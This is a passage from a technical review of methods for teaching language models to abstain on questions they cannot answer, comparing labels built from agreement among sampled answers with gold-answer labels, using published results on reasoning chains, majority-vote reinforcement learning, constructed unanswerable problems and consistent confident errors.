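Comparing steps directly would count A and B as disagreeing. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) instead cuts each chain partway and has the model write the rest again. Chains with correct answers returned to their original answer more often than chains with wrong ones. Weighting votes by how often this happened matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. An early misreading may still go undetected, because a model that restarts chain C after "30%" will probably reach $28 again.

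*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) compares whole chains. It links them by shared answers, similar reasoning and the model's confidence, then finds the most cohesive group, so it can choose a correct minority over a larger wrong group. But similar reasoning can also come from a shared mistake, and C and D look more alike than A and B.

### How well final answers predict correctness

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They compared how well right answers could be told from wrong ones using agreement and using the confidence, from 0 to 100, that each model stated with its answer. The table gives average AUROCs.

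| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 chain | Agreement, 2 chains | Agreement, 8 chains | Both signals, 2 chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.706 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.633 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Agreement between two chains has only two possible values, which helps explain why it is a weak signal with so few chains. Averaging the two signals over two chains worked better than using either signal alone over eight chains.

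The AUROC for agreement varied widely between tasks. With eight chains, it was 0.900 on AIME, a set of 60 competition problems, but 0.707 on the much easier GSM8K and 0.666 on history. For one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was only 0.597 on GSM8K.

High agreement can also go with a high error rate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test models without reasoning training. GPT-4.1 had the highest average agreement, 0.89, but the weakest correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was correct, 0.20. When over 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. Students on a graduate course collected these samples without recording the exact model versions, so the figure is approximate.

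### Whether reasoning narrows the spread of answers

Reasoning models differ from ordinary models in training as well as in how they answer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their parameters. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

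To measure the spread of wrong answers, he computed the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem match:

collision = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples and n(a) is the number that give the wrong answer a. The collision is 0.57 if eight wrong samples split 6/2 between two answers, and 0 if all eight differ.

Reasoning raised the collision in all ten comparisons, across two models and five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the collision rose from 0.379 to 0.509, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi compared only problems on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

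Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike but also rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Fewer questions should therefore be labeled "abstain", but each of those is more likely to be mislabeled "answer" because the model repeats its mistake across samples.

The net effect on agreement as a signal was slightly negative:

| Model and test | AUROC, reasoning off | AUROC, reasoning on |
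|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH-500 | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| 8B, other four benchmarks | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| 32B, MATH-500 | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| 32B, other four benchmarks | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Switching reasoning off helped on only three of the five benchmarks, and among the eight models in the study, the reasoning models did very slightly better on average.

There is less evidence about chain length. Del and colleagues found agreement much weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, but they gave both settings the same token budget, so the longer chains also meant fewer samples. Althoubi cites a 2025 experiment in which Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue past their natural stopping point. The answers became more varied and less accurate, so extra length doesn't always increase agreement.

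Althoubi's results also cast doubt on a labelling method that takes less compute, which is to choose abstention examples by the average log-probability of a single answer, as Asaria and colleagues did. When Althoubi combined six signals to predict correctness, a high log-probability for the final answer raised the predicted chance that the 8-billion-parameter model was right with reasoning off, but lowered it with reasoning on. The chain usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability may only show that the answer follows from the chain. Entropy over the eight sampled answers remained a good signal for every model, with average AUROCs from 0.828 to 0.879.

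### Ten short answers or ten long chains

Long chains change the cost of labelling. The hospital example can be repeated with a reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per chain, at the same assumed price per token and with 30 tokens for a short answer:

| Item | Short answers | Reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in ten samples | 300 | 50,000 |
| Generation for 10,000 questions, including standard responses | $33 | $5,500 |
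| Comparing the answers | $1,200 to $6,200 with a 70-billion-parameter model | almost nothing if they are numbers |

Generation costs about 167 times as much, but simple matching can avoid most of the comparison cost. The total is still well below the $30,000 assumed for gold answers. With chains of 30,000 tokens, however, generation alone would cost $33,000. Del and colleagues set a limit of 60,000 tokens per chain.

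Sampling two chains plus a standard response would reduce the cost from $5,500 to $1,500. Del and colleagues' results suggest that adding stated confidence could make up for having fewer samples, but they tested error detection, not training labels.

### Few studies use this agreement to teach abstention

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on abstention examples labeled by agreement among long reasoning chains. FISCORE comes close by rewarding confidence according to agreement, but it uses factual questions and gold answers.

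The supervised recipe also needs a change for reasoning models. If a question is labeled "answer", a sampled chain can serve as the training target. If it is labeled "abstain", every sampled chain may end in an answer, so the developer has to find or write a chain that leads to "I don't know".

Reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes its own chains. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sample eight responses per question and compute p, the share of attempted answers that match the gold answer. They then add 1 − 2p to the training signal for each response that abstains. With one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p is 1/6, so 0.67 is added for each abstention. If every attempted answer is right, p is 1, so 1 is subtracted.

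A developer could replace p with the majority share, but Pan and colleagues didn't test that. Their own version beat TruthRL's fixed reward on only 17 of 31 test sets, and they trained each model once.

Training with verified outcomes can produce useful abstention in maths. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reduced the share of wrong answers on AIME from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Abstentions must therefore have risen by about 73 points. Standard reinforcement learning sometimes got stuck with a model that always abstained. They avoided this by maximising:

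(1 − c) ln P(right) + c ln(1 − P(wrong))

The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the model should avoid errors. As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, the first term falls without limit, which keeps pushing the model to solve problems.

But even with gold answers, a model's abstentions may not match how reliably it can solve each problem. In one run in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model learned to abstain on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight samples before training, and on 1% of the rest. When the penalty for wrong answers was about three times as large, it abstained on at least 99% of all problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight samples.

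Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found that the number of "I don't know" examples used in training can matter more than which examples are chosen. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning on maths problems. When they picked the abstention examples by the model's errors, the final model got 21.3% of answers right and 33.7% wrong. When they picked 30% of the examples at random, it got 35% right and 26% wrong. They suspect the error-based set contained too many refusals, around 60%. The test set had only about 100 problems, so the comparison is rough.

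### When the commonest answer becomes the reward

Some methods use agreement to train a model to solve problems rather than to abstain. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers a question many times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct. Responses with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

Suppose six of ten chains give the wrong price for a shirt, $28, and four give the right one, $28.80. After GRPO rescales the rewards, each wrong chain gets +0.82 and each right one gets −1.22. Training then makes $28 more likely, so the wrong majority will probably be larger in the next ten chains. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this feedback loop and reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

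*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this effect in a small Qwen2.5 model on AIME problems. The most common answer's share rose to nearly 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

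A developer who checks only how often the rewards are correct could miss that training is reinforcing a wrong answer. If four of ten chains share one wrong answer and the other six each give a different wrong answer, the six chains are correctly given zero reward, but training reinforces the answer shared by the four. In an audit of TTRL on maths problems, *TRUER* (2026) found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training.

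This kind of training also makes agreement labels collected afterward less reliable, because the samples come to agree whether or not the model has learned anything. A developer who plans to use both can avoid this by collecting the labels first, although some "abstain" labels could become outdated if the training then improves accuracy.

### RESTRAIN

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, changed majority-vote training in three ways:

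1. Every sampled answer serves as a possible correct answer, and more frequent answers get more weight.
2. If fewer than three of 16 responses share the most common answer, no response earns a reward and all of them get a penalty.
3. Questions with low agreement have less influence on training. A frozen copy of the original model supplies this agreement score.

In the shirt example, suppose the weights are 0.6 for $28 and 0.4 for $28.80. The two answers now push the model in opposite directions, and the net push towards $28 is a fifth of what it was. RESTRAIN therefore slows the growth of a wrong majority but doesn't reverse it.

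Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 maths problems. These are average accuracies in percent:

| Training | Four maths tests | Two science tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 40.0 | 46.5 | 42.2 |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| Gold answers | 49.0 | 56.2 | 51.4 |

RESTRAIN nearly matched training with gold answers overall, but only because it did better on the science tests; on maths, it was 2.9 points behind. With a second model, OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base, the overall averages were 30.6% for TTRL, 35.8% for RESTRAIN and 39.6% with gold answers. The largest gain in the paper's summary, a relative gain of 140.7% on AIME problems, comes from this second model, which scored 2.7% with TTRL and 6.5% with RESTRAIN.

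On MATH-500, TTRL's accuracy rose at first and then collapsed after about 50 training steps, while RESTRAIN's stayed stable. Without the weighting of all answers, RESTRAIN's average fell to 37.5%, slightly below the untrained model's. It was 42.1% without the penalty and 47.7% without the question weights.

The penalty was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the minimum group size from three responses to five reduced accuracy substantially, and a developer without gold answers would have trouble finding the right value.

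RESTRAIN's penalty makes the sampled responses less likely but doesn't train the model to say "I don't know", so it doesn't teach abstention. Its test for low agreement could be used to select examples for abstention training, but Yu and colleagues didn't try this.

### Agreeing on an invented assumption

Removing the price from the shirt problem makes it unanswerable. A model might still assume a price of $100, a convenient number for percentages, and answer $72 in all ten samples. The agreement label would then be "answer", and fine-tuning would teach the model to invent prices.

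If the chains assumed different prices, their answers would vary and the label would correctly be "abstain". If all ten pointed out that the price was missing, the label would be "answer", but the training target would be a sensible reply.

Reasoning models tend to fill in information that a problem leaves out. In examples from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), ordinary models soon identified that a problem lacked information, while reasoning models wrote long responses and sometimes answered from their own assumptions. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built from 20 datasets, found that reasoning fine-tuning worsened abstention by 24% on average, though *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that this average covers only two pairs of models.

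A false premise in the question can have the same effect. In one example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a text mentioned 14 items but no price. When the question added only that the seller was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question claimed that each item sold for $3, the model answered $42 and didn't mention that the text gave no such price. Repeated samples would probably agree on $42.

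None of this directly measures how often samples agree on an invented assumption, so the size of the problem for agreement labels is unknown. Measuring it would require deciding which replies are acceptable. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026), which tests models on 274 flawed problems, distinguishes silently inventing a fact from stating an assumption, giving a conditional answer, abstaining, and asking for the missing information. A reply such as "if the shirt costs $100, the customer pays $72" may be acceptable, even though its final answer matches the invented one.

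### Building the unanswerable questions instead

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) trains on problems constructed to be unanswerable, so the label comes from the problem's construction, not from the model's samples. One example gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that silently sets y to 0 would get about 0.62 every time, but the label is "abstain" however well its samples agree.

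They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3, a larger model. Then they used reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable problems. Besides a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Reply | Answerable problem | Unanswerable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the correct reason | −1 | 1 |
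| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

On answerable problems, the program checks the answer against a gold answer. On unanswerable ones, a small language model checks whether the reply identifies what is missing.

The table below gives results in percent on Abstain-Test, their set of about 2,900 questions.

| Model | Abstains if unanswerable | Also gives the correct reason | Correct if answerable | Abstains if answerable |
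|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.4 | 0.6 | 48.8 | 18.8 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 20.4 |
| Trained without unanswerable problems | 4.4 | 3.1 | 67.5 | 0.5 |
| Trained without the −1 penalty | 82.4 | 63.8 | 46.1 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model | 52.2 | 46.5 | 78.6 | 8.5 |

Abstain-R1 answered more questions correctly than the original model, but scored about 10 points lower than the version trained only on answerable problems. Learning to abstain therefore reduced the number of correct answers, though comparing Abstain-R1 only with the original model would not show this.

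The rewards also don't teach the model to say "I don't know" when a solvable problem is too hard for it. On such a problem, a wrong guess carries no penalty, but "I don't know" loses a point. So a model with no chance of finding the answer still earns more by guessing, unless the problem is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

A developer could use constructed problems to teach the model to notice missing information and, where its sampled answers vary, agreement labels to teach it to decline problems it can't solve. The constructed problems should resemble the questions users will ask, because Abstain-R1's skill transferred unevenly. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test it hadn't trained on, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose only from 30.0% to 40.1%.

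## Questions the model gets wrong every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer to an ordinary question every time, a developer without gold answers cannot tell from the samples that it is wrong. A developer who constructs unanswerable problems does not have this difficulty with them, because they are known in advance to have no answer.

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 540 of them consistently, and 400 wrong, 120 of them consistently.

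| Agreement label | Standard response right | Standard response wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 540 | 120 | 660 |
| abstain | 60 | 280 | 340 |

The "answer" label covers 660 questions, and for 18% of them the training target is a wrong answer. A model that learned these labels perfectly would reduce its error rate on the questions it answers from 40% to 18%. But its remaining errors would all be consistent, and a user who has seen the model decline a third of questions may well trust the answers it does give.

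Fine-tuning on the 120 wrong targets probably changes those answers very little. If the model already gives a wrong answer with probability 0.98, that target adds only 0.02 to the loss. The main harm is that the model never learns to decline such questions.

### Why more samples don't help

More samples can expose errors that looked consistent by chance. A wrong answer with probability 0.8 appears in all ten samples 11% of the time, but almost never in all 40. The 120 questions here are the ones the model still gets consistently wrong after more sampling. If it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.98, that answer will appear in about 98 of a hundred samples, and drawing a thousand will only give a more precise estimate of the 0.98. Many of the 540 right answers appear in the same share of samples, so drawing more won't separate them from these wrong answers.

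A stricter threshold can raise the share of wrong answers in the "answer" group. If the group has 540 right answers and 120 wrong ones, and the stricter threshold removes 90 right and 10 wrong, the wrong share rises from 18% to 20%.

### How often models repeat a wrong answer

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer SQuAD questions ten times each. For about 12% of the questions it got wrong, all ten outputs were identical. The 12% excludes wrong answers that the model repeated in different words, which also have zero semantic entropy.

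Agreement labels usually allow some disagreement among the samples, so more wrong answers pass. Li and colleagues also set an entropy threshold that 80% of right answers would pass. On SQuAD, 30.3% of wrong answers passed it, and on Natural Questions 33.7% did. The invented example, with 120 of 400 errors (30%), is therefore realistic.

The damage also depends on how many questions the model gets wrong. The three models in that study answered about 27% of SQuAD questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, the threshold would pass 216 right answers and 221 wrong ones, so about half of the "answer" targets would be false.

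Another estimate comes from answers with very high probability. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions, trained further as assistants. It used 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. It counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's counts.

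| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Faulty grading explains very little of this. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493.

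Huang and colleagues then sampled ten more answers to questions with confident errors. They report that, at temperature 0.7, 68.4% of the errors recurred for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. At temperature 1, which Tjandra and colleagues used for their labels, the figures drop to 44.1% and 49.5%.

The meaning of "recurred" is also unclear, because the paper applies the percentage to errors in one place and to samples in another. It is very unlikely to mean that all ten answers were identical. At temperature 0.2, the reported recurrence is 94.2% and the average entropy of the ten answers is 0.182. If 94.2% of the errors had zero entropy, the other 5.8% would have to average 3.1, but the entropy of ten answers can't exceed 2.30 nats. In bits the limit is 3.32, but an average of 3.1 would still require nearly all ten answers to differ, which is implausible at such a low temperature.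 The share of these errors that are repeated in all ten samples is therefore probably well below 68.4%.

### Does post-training make semantic entropy useless?

*The Alignment Paradox* found that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. If that held for all questions, agreement labels for any chat model would be close to random.

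The passage that gives these figures doesn't specify which questions they are based on. The paper's closest detection results cover only confident answers, 500 right and 500 wrong for each model. On those answers, agreement among ten samples scored 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen. Selecting only answers with very high probability had already removed most of the questions on which samples disagree.

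The 1,000-question example shows how much this selection affects AUROC. If we score each question as either consistent or inconsistent, the AUROC is 0.80 over all 1,000 questions. Over the 660 consistent ones, it is exactly 0.50, because they all have the same score.

Semantic entropy still works on post-trained models when the questions are unselected. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.657 to 0.778 for three such models on three question sets, before any extra tuning. The 0.51 therefore most likely applies only to questions that agreement has already failed to sort.

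*The Confidence Manifold* reports AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy with four models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite misconceptions. Probes trained on gold labels reached 0.80 to 0.94. Part of this gap may come from the test's design, which pairs a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A score that depends only on the question is the same for both answers, so its AUROC can't rise far above 0.5.

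On more ordinary questions, *The Confidence Manifold* found that an output-based score worked about as well as a probe on the model's hidden states. The score was Qwen2-7B's own estimate that an answer was true, and its AUROC was 0.93 to 0.95 on three datasets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA.

### Why a model repeats the same mistake

If enough people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model's samples will agree on this misconception, just as they agree on the wrong opening date for the Suez Canal.

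**Errors in the training data.** Even a mistake that few people believe can lead a model to give the same wrong answer every time. If one reference work prints the wrong year for a minor battle and a few websites copy it, the right year may never appear in the training data. Facts also go out of date. A model trained before an election may name the previous mayor ten times out of ten, which was correct when its training text was written. None of the studies here measures how many consistent errors come from either source.

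**Missing facts and strong associations.** One confident error in the audit by Huang and colleagues was the claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. John le Carré wrote it, but Fleming's name is closely associated with spy novels. Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month, so most of these errors probably aren't famous misconceptions.

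When a model is confidently wrong about a well-known fact, the right answer often still ranks high among its predictions. For 46% of Mistral's confident errors on TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer was among the model's five most probable tokens. On PopQA, which has more obscure questions, the share was only 21%, and the median rank of the right token was 42.

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it knows the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then added text before each question. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a hard test on which guessing was better than leaving a blank. Both versions led models to answer some of the questions incorrectly.

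Between 10% and 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure used, had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Some had both high probability and low semantic entropy. Simhi and colleagues excluded questions on which the model treats a wrong answer as true, so their percentages can't be added to the 12% from SQuAD.

The prompt used to sample answers for labelling may differ from the prompt in the deployed product. A question correctly labelled "answer" under a plain prompt can therefore still get a confident wrong answer when a company's instructions come before it.

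**Post-training.** Tülu 3 is an openly documented model built on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and its developers published a checkpoint after every stage. Huang and colleagues used these to trace where the confident errors appear:

| After this stage | Confident errors | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 13% |

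They blame DPO in particular. Its loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected text. On a subject the model knows nothing about, it can still lower the loss by becoming more certain of whichever answer it already favours.

Their claim that most of the increase comes from changed parameters, rather than from the chat format of the prompts, is harder to accept. When they gave three post-trained models the questions without the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B and from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 18 and 92 such errors, so removing the format eliminated 49%, 85% and 66% of the increase.

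The paper's tables are also inconsistent about accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after post-training in one table but rises on both datasets in another. The exact multiples are therefore not very reliable, though confident errors increase in every version.

### Two opposite uses of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a wrong answer that is arbitrary, so another sample may well give a different answer. Semantic entropy detects these well. Yarin Gal, one of those colleagues, also co-wrote *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same word for an error that persists across every paraphrase, instruction and sampling setting tried.

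Kim and colleagues call an error a "semantic illusion" if at least one of those attempts produces the right answer. They borrowed the name from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People readily answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.

Neither of their categories matches consistent errors exactly. By their definition, a model confabulates if it never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty. A model that gives ten different wrong years therefore confabulates under both definitions, and agreement labels correctly mark that question as one the model doesn't know. Comparing detection results across papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

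### Would gold labels do any better?

One could defend agreement labels by arguing that gold labels couldn't fix these questions either. After training, the model has to use its own hidden states to decide whether to abstain. If those states look the same for a repeated mistake as for a learned fact, the model can't learn a general rule from gold "abstain" labels. It could only memorise the 120 questions or start declining others that it knows.

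Huang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities and looked for the layer at which the final choice became the most probable and stayed so. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this happened at layer 28.4 on average for confident errors and 27.3 for confident correct answers. They conclude that the model's internal states give no early sign that a confident answer is wrong.

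Their own probes weaken that conclusion. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of three versions of Mistral-7B, using 2,000 confident right answers and 2,000 confident wrong ones, and got AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the layer and version. Even the entropy of the final layer's token probabilities, which needs no training, reached an AUROC of 0.686 for Mistral and 0.732 for Qwen on answers where agreement was close to chance at telling right from wrong.

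A probe with an AUROC of 0.8 would reduce the problem but not solve it. Suppose the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the 540 right answers and one for the 120 wrong ones. A developer who accepts losing 10% of the right answers would remove 54 of them and about 56 wrong ones. That leaves 486 right and about 64 wrong, so the wrong share falls from 18% to about 12%.

In practice, an abstaining model may do worse than the probes in *The Confidence Manifold*. It must usually decide before it writes an answer, while the probes use hidden states from after an answer that the researchers supplied. The probes also transferred badly between datasets when they were trained on only one. Even if a separate classifier can find the information in the hidden states, fine-tuning may not teach the model to use it.

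The defence is still too strong. When a model consistently makes the same error, its samples agree as they do when it knows the answer, but its hidden states differ somewhat. Training with gold labels could learn from that difference on the 120 questions, whereas agreement labels wrongly mark the model as knowing the answer to all of them.

### Sampling from the base model

Base models make fewer confident errors, so a developer could draw the ten samples from the base version and check whether they match the post-trained model's standard response. Tian and colleagues took their confidence samples from a base model when they scored biographies. Developers who start from an open model can often download its base version.

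Comparing error counts alone may overstate the benefit, because base models also give lower probabilities to their right answers. For one Mistral base model, lowering the cutoff for "confident" from 0.95 to 0.80 raised the number of confident errors from 186 to 1,341. A fair comparison would set each model's cutoff so that both keep the same number of right answers.

Using the base model can help with overconfidence from post-training, but it does not reveal errors that the model learned from its own training text. In the TruthfulQA comparison, semantic entropy scored only 0.56 and 0.60 on two base models, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium.

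A less drastic option for a developer who has no base model is to sample from the post-trained model without its chat format. This might avoid part of the overconfidence, since the error counts fell considerably when Huang and colleagues removed the format.

### Paraphrasing the question

A developer can ask ten paraphrases of a question once each instead of asking the same question ten times. The number of answers stays the same, and the only extra work is writing the paraphrases, which a language model can do.

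Kim and colleagues tried 30 paraphrases of each question. For questions where at least one paraphrase corrected the error, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was only 17% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. A majority vote would therefore usually still be wrong, but the disagreement is enough to label the question "abstain".

If each paraphrase has a 15% chance of producing the right answer, at least one of ten will do so 80% of the time. If the rule requires nine of the ten answers to match, at least two answers must differ to break agreement, which happens 46% of the time. The true figure could be higher, because some paraphrases may produce other wrong answers.

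About ten paraphrases seem to be enough. In the same study, sorting errors into illusions and confabulations using ten paraphrases gave results that agreed well with those from all 30 (a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A developer needs gold answers to sort the errors, but not to measure agreement across paraphrases.

Changing the text around the question may also help. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that Llama made with certainty on TriviaQA in their child and student settings. When certainty was measured by token probability, about 27% of the errors that were certain in at least one setting were certain in both. The overlap expected by chance was 4%, so these errors aren't just noise. But nearly three quarters were certain errors in only one setting, and sampling across both could have exposed many of them.

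Paraphrasing questions and adding misleading prompts puts more "abstain" labels on questions the model knows. A careless paraphrase can change what the question asks, and a misleading prompt can make the model give a wrong answer when it would otherwise have been right. The developer should check a sample of the paraphrases by hand before using them.

### Consulting a second model

A second model can expose a mistake that it doesn't make itself. The question about le Carré's novel is a good candidate, since a model that has learned more about his work won't name Fleming. A difference in training text can be enough, as with the two otherwise identical models that Kadavath and colleagues compared.

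Suppose the developer keeps the "answer" label only if a second model gives the same answer, and the second model disagrees on 80 of the 120 consistent errors and 15% of the 540 consistent right answers. Then 459 right answers and 40 wrong ones keep the label. The wrong share falls from 18% to 8%, but 81 right answers lose the label.

Checking one model's answers against another's works better when the two make different mistakes. Models trained on much the same web pages will tend to share misconceptions, so their agreement can make a false answer look better supported. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, since Qwen3-14B made more confident errors than Qwen3-8B.

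If the second model is far stronger than the first, the developer is in effect using it as an answer key. This can be sensible, but the stronger model's mistakes then end up in the labels, as errors in a set of gold answers would.

Asking the model to review its own answer does not reliably remove confident errors while keeping right answers. When Huang and colleagues tested this on the Tülu 3 model after DPO, the review eliminated 99.5% of the confident errors but kept only 1.9% of the right answers. With Qwen3-8B, it kept nearly all the right answers but eliminated only 6% of the errors.

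### Training for more varied answers

Li and colleagues try to make the model's mistakes less uniform before sampling from it. For each training question, they have a language model reword the reference answer several times, then fine-tune the target model on all the versions. They also use DPO to make the target model prefer a list of varied wordings over a repetitive one. All the versions mean the same thing, but the hope is that a model used to varying its words will also vary its meaning when it doesn't know the answer.

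On Natural Questions, with the threshold again set to pass 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers that passed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% after the varied fine-tuning. On SQuAD, it fell from 30.3% to 22.4%.

Not all of the improvement comes from variety, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same task also helped. These are average AUROCs for semantic entropy over the three models and three question sets:

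| Tuning before sampling | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.712 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.736 |
| Varied wordings | 0.749 |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.746 |
| Both varied methods | 0.761 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the total gain. The varied wordings also lowered accuracy. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 69.3% to 60.8% with them, but barely changed with the preference method alone.

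A developer can avoid that loss by tuning a copy of the model, sampling from the copy and training the original on the resulting labels. Li and colleagues report that entropy from a tuned model predicts errors in the original model's answers.

The method still needs reference answers, because every set of wordings starts from one. A developer could build the sets from a public dataset and then sample on private questions. Starting from the model's own answers would remove the need for references, but it would train the model to reword its consistent errors, which might reinforce them.

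### Limiting overconfidence during post-training

Developers who run their own preference training can try to prevent the problem during that training. Huang and colleagues cap how large a gap between preferred and rejected responses DPO rewards, and they lower the cap on questions where the original model was uncertain. Their method uses preference pairs and no gold answers.

A Mistral model made 1,615 confident errors before DPO training. After one pass through the preference data, it made 1,630 with ordinary DPO and 1,591 with the version that has a ceiling. After eight passes, the counts were 2,409 and 1,559. The ceiling mostly prevents further damage from long training and removes few of the existing errors.

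### Finding a truth signal without labels

The last option uses hidden states. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the hidden states along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, without using labels for which of the two is true. In *The Confidence Manifold*, it reached AUROCs of 0.85 for Mistral-7B and 0.80 for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, far above semantic entropy's 0.55 and 0.58. For GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, it reached only 0.54 and 0.61.

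Those results again come from answers the researchers supplied, so they don't show how well the method would detect a model's own consistent errors. The method also finds a direction without identifying which end means "true". To determine that, the developer needs at least a few statements already known to be true or false.

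## Agreement labels against gold-answer labels

Three research teams have trained models on both agreement labels and gold-answer labels, and their results conflict. Agreement labels did better in most of the first two teams' tests, and gold labels did better in most of the third's. In principle, gold labels should train the better model because, unlike agreement labels, they can mark a repeated mistake "abstain".

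### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison trains the same model on the same questions in the same way, so that only the labels differ. The target responses for questions labeled "answer" should also match. If one version trains on the gold answers and the other on its own standard responses, the first may do better just because it learned new facts.

Both trained models should also answer the same share of questions, because any model can make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

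| Measure | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 5% | 80% |
| Risk (error rate among the answers) | 1% | 10% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Right answers, out of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Right minus wrong | 4.9% | 64% |
| Distance from ideal behaviour | 0.67 | 0.21 |

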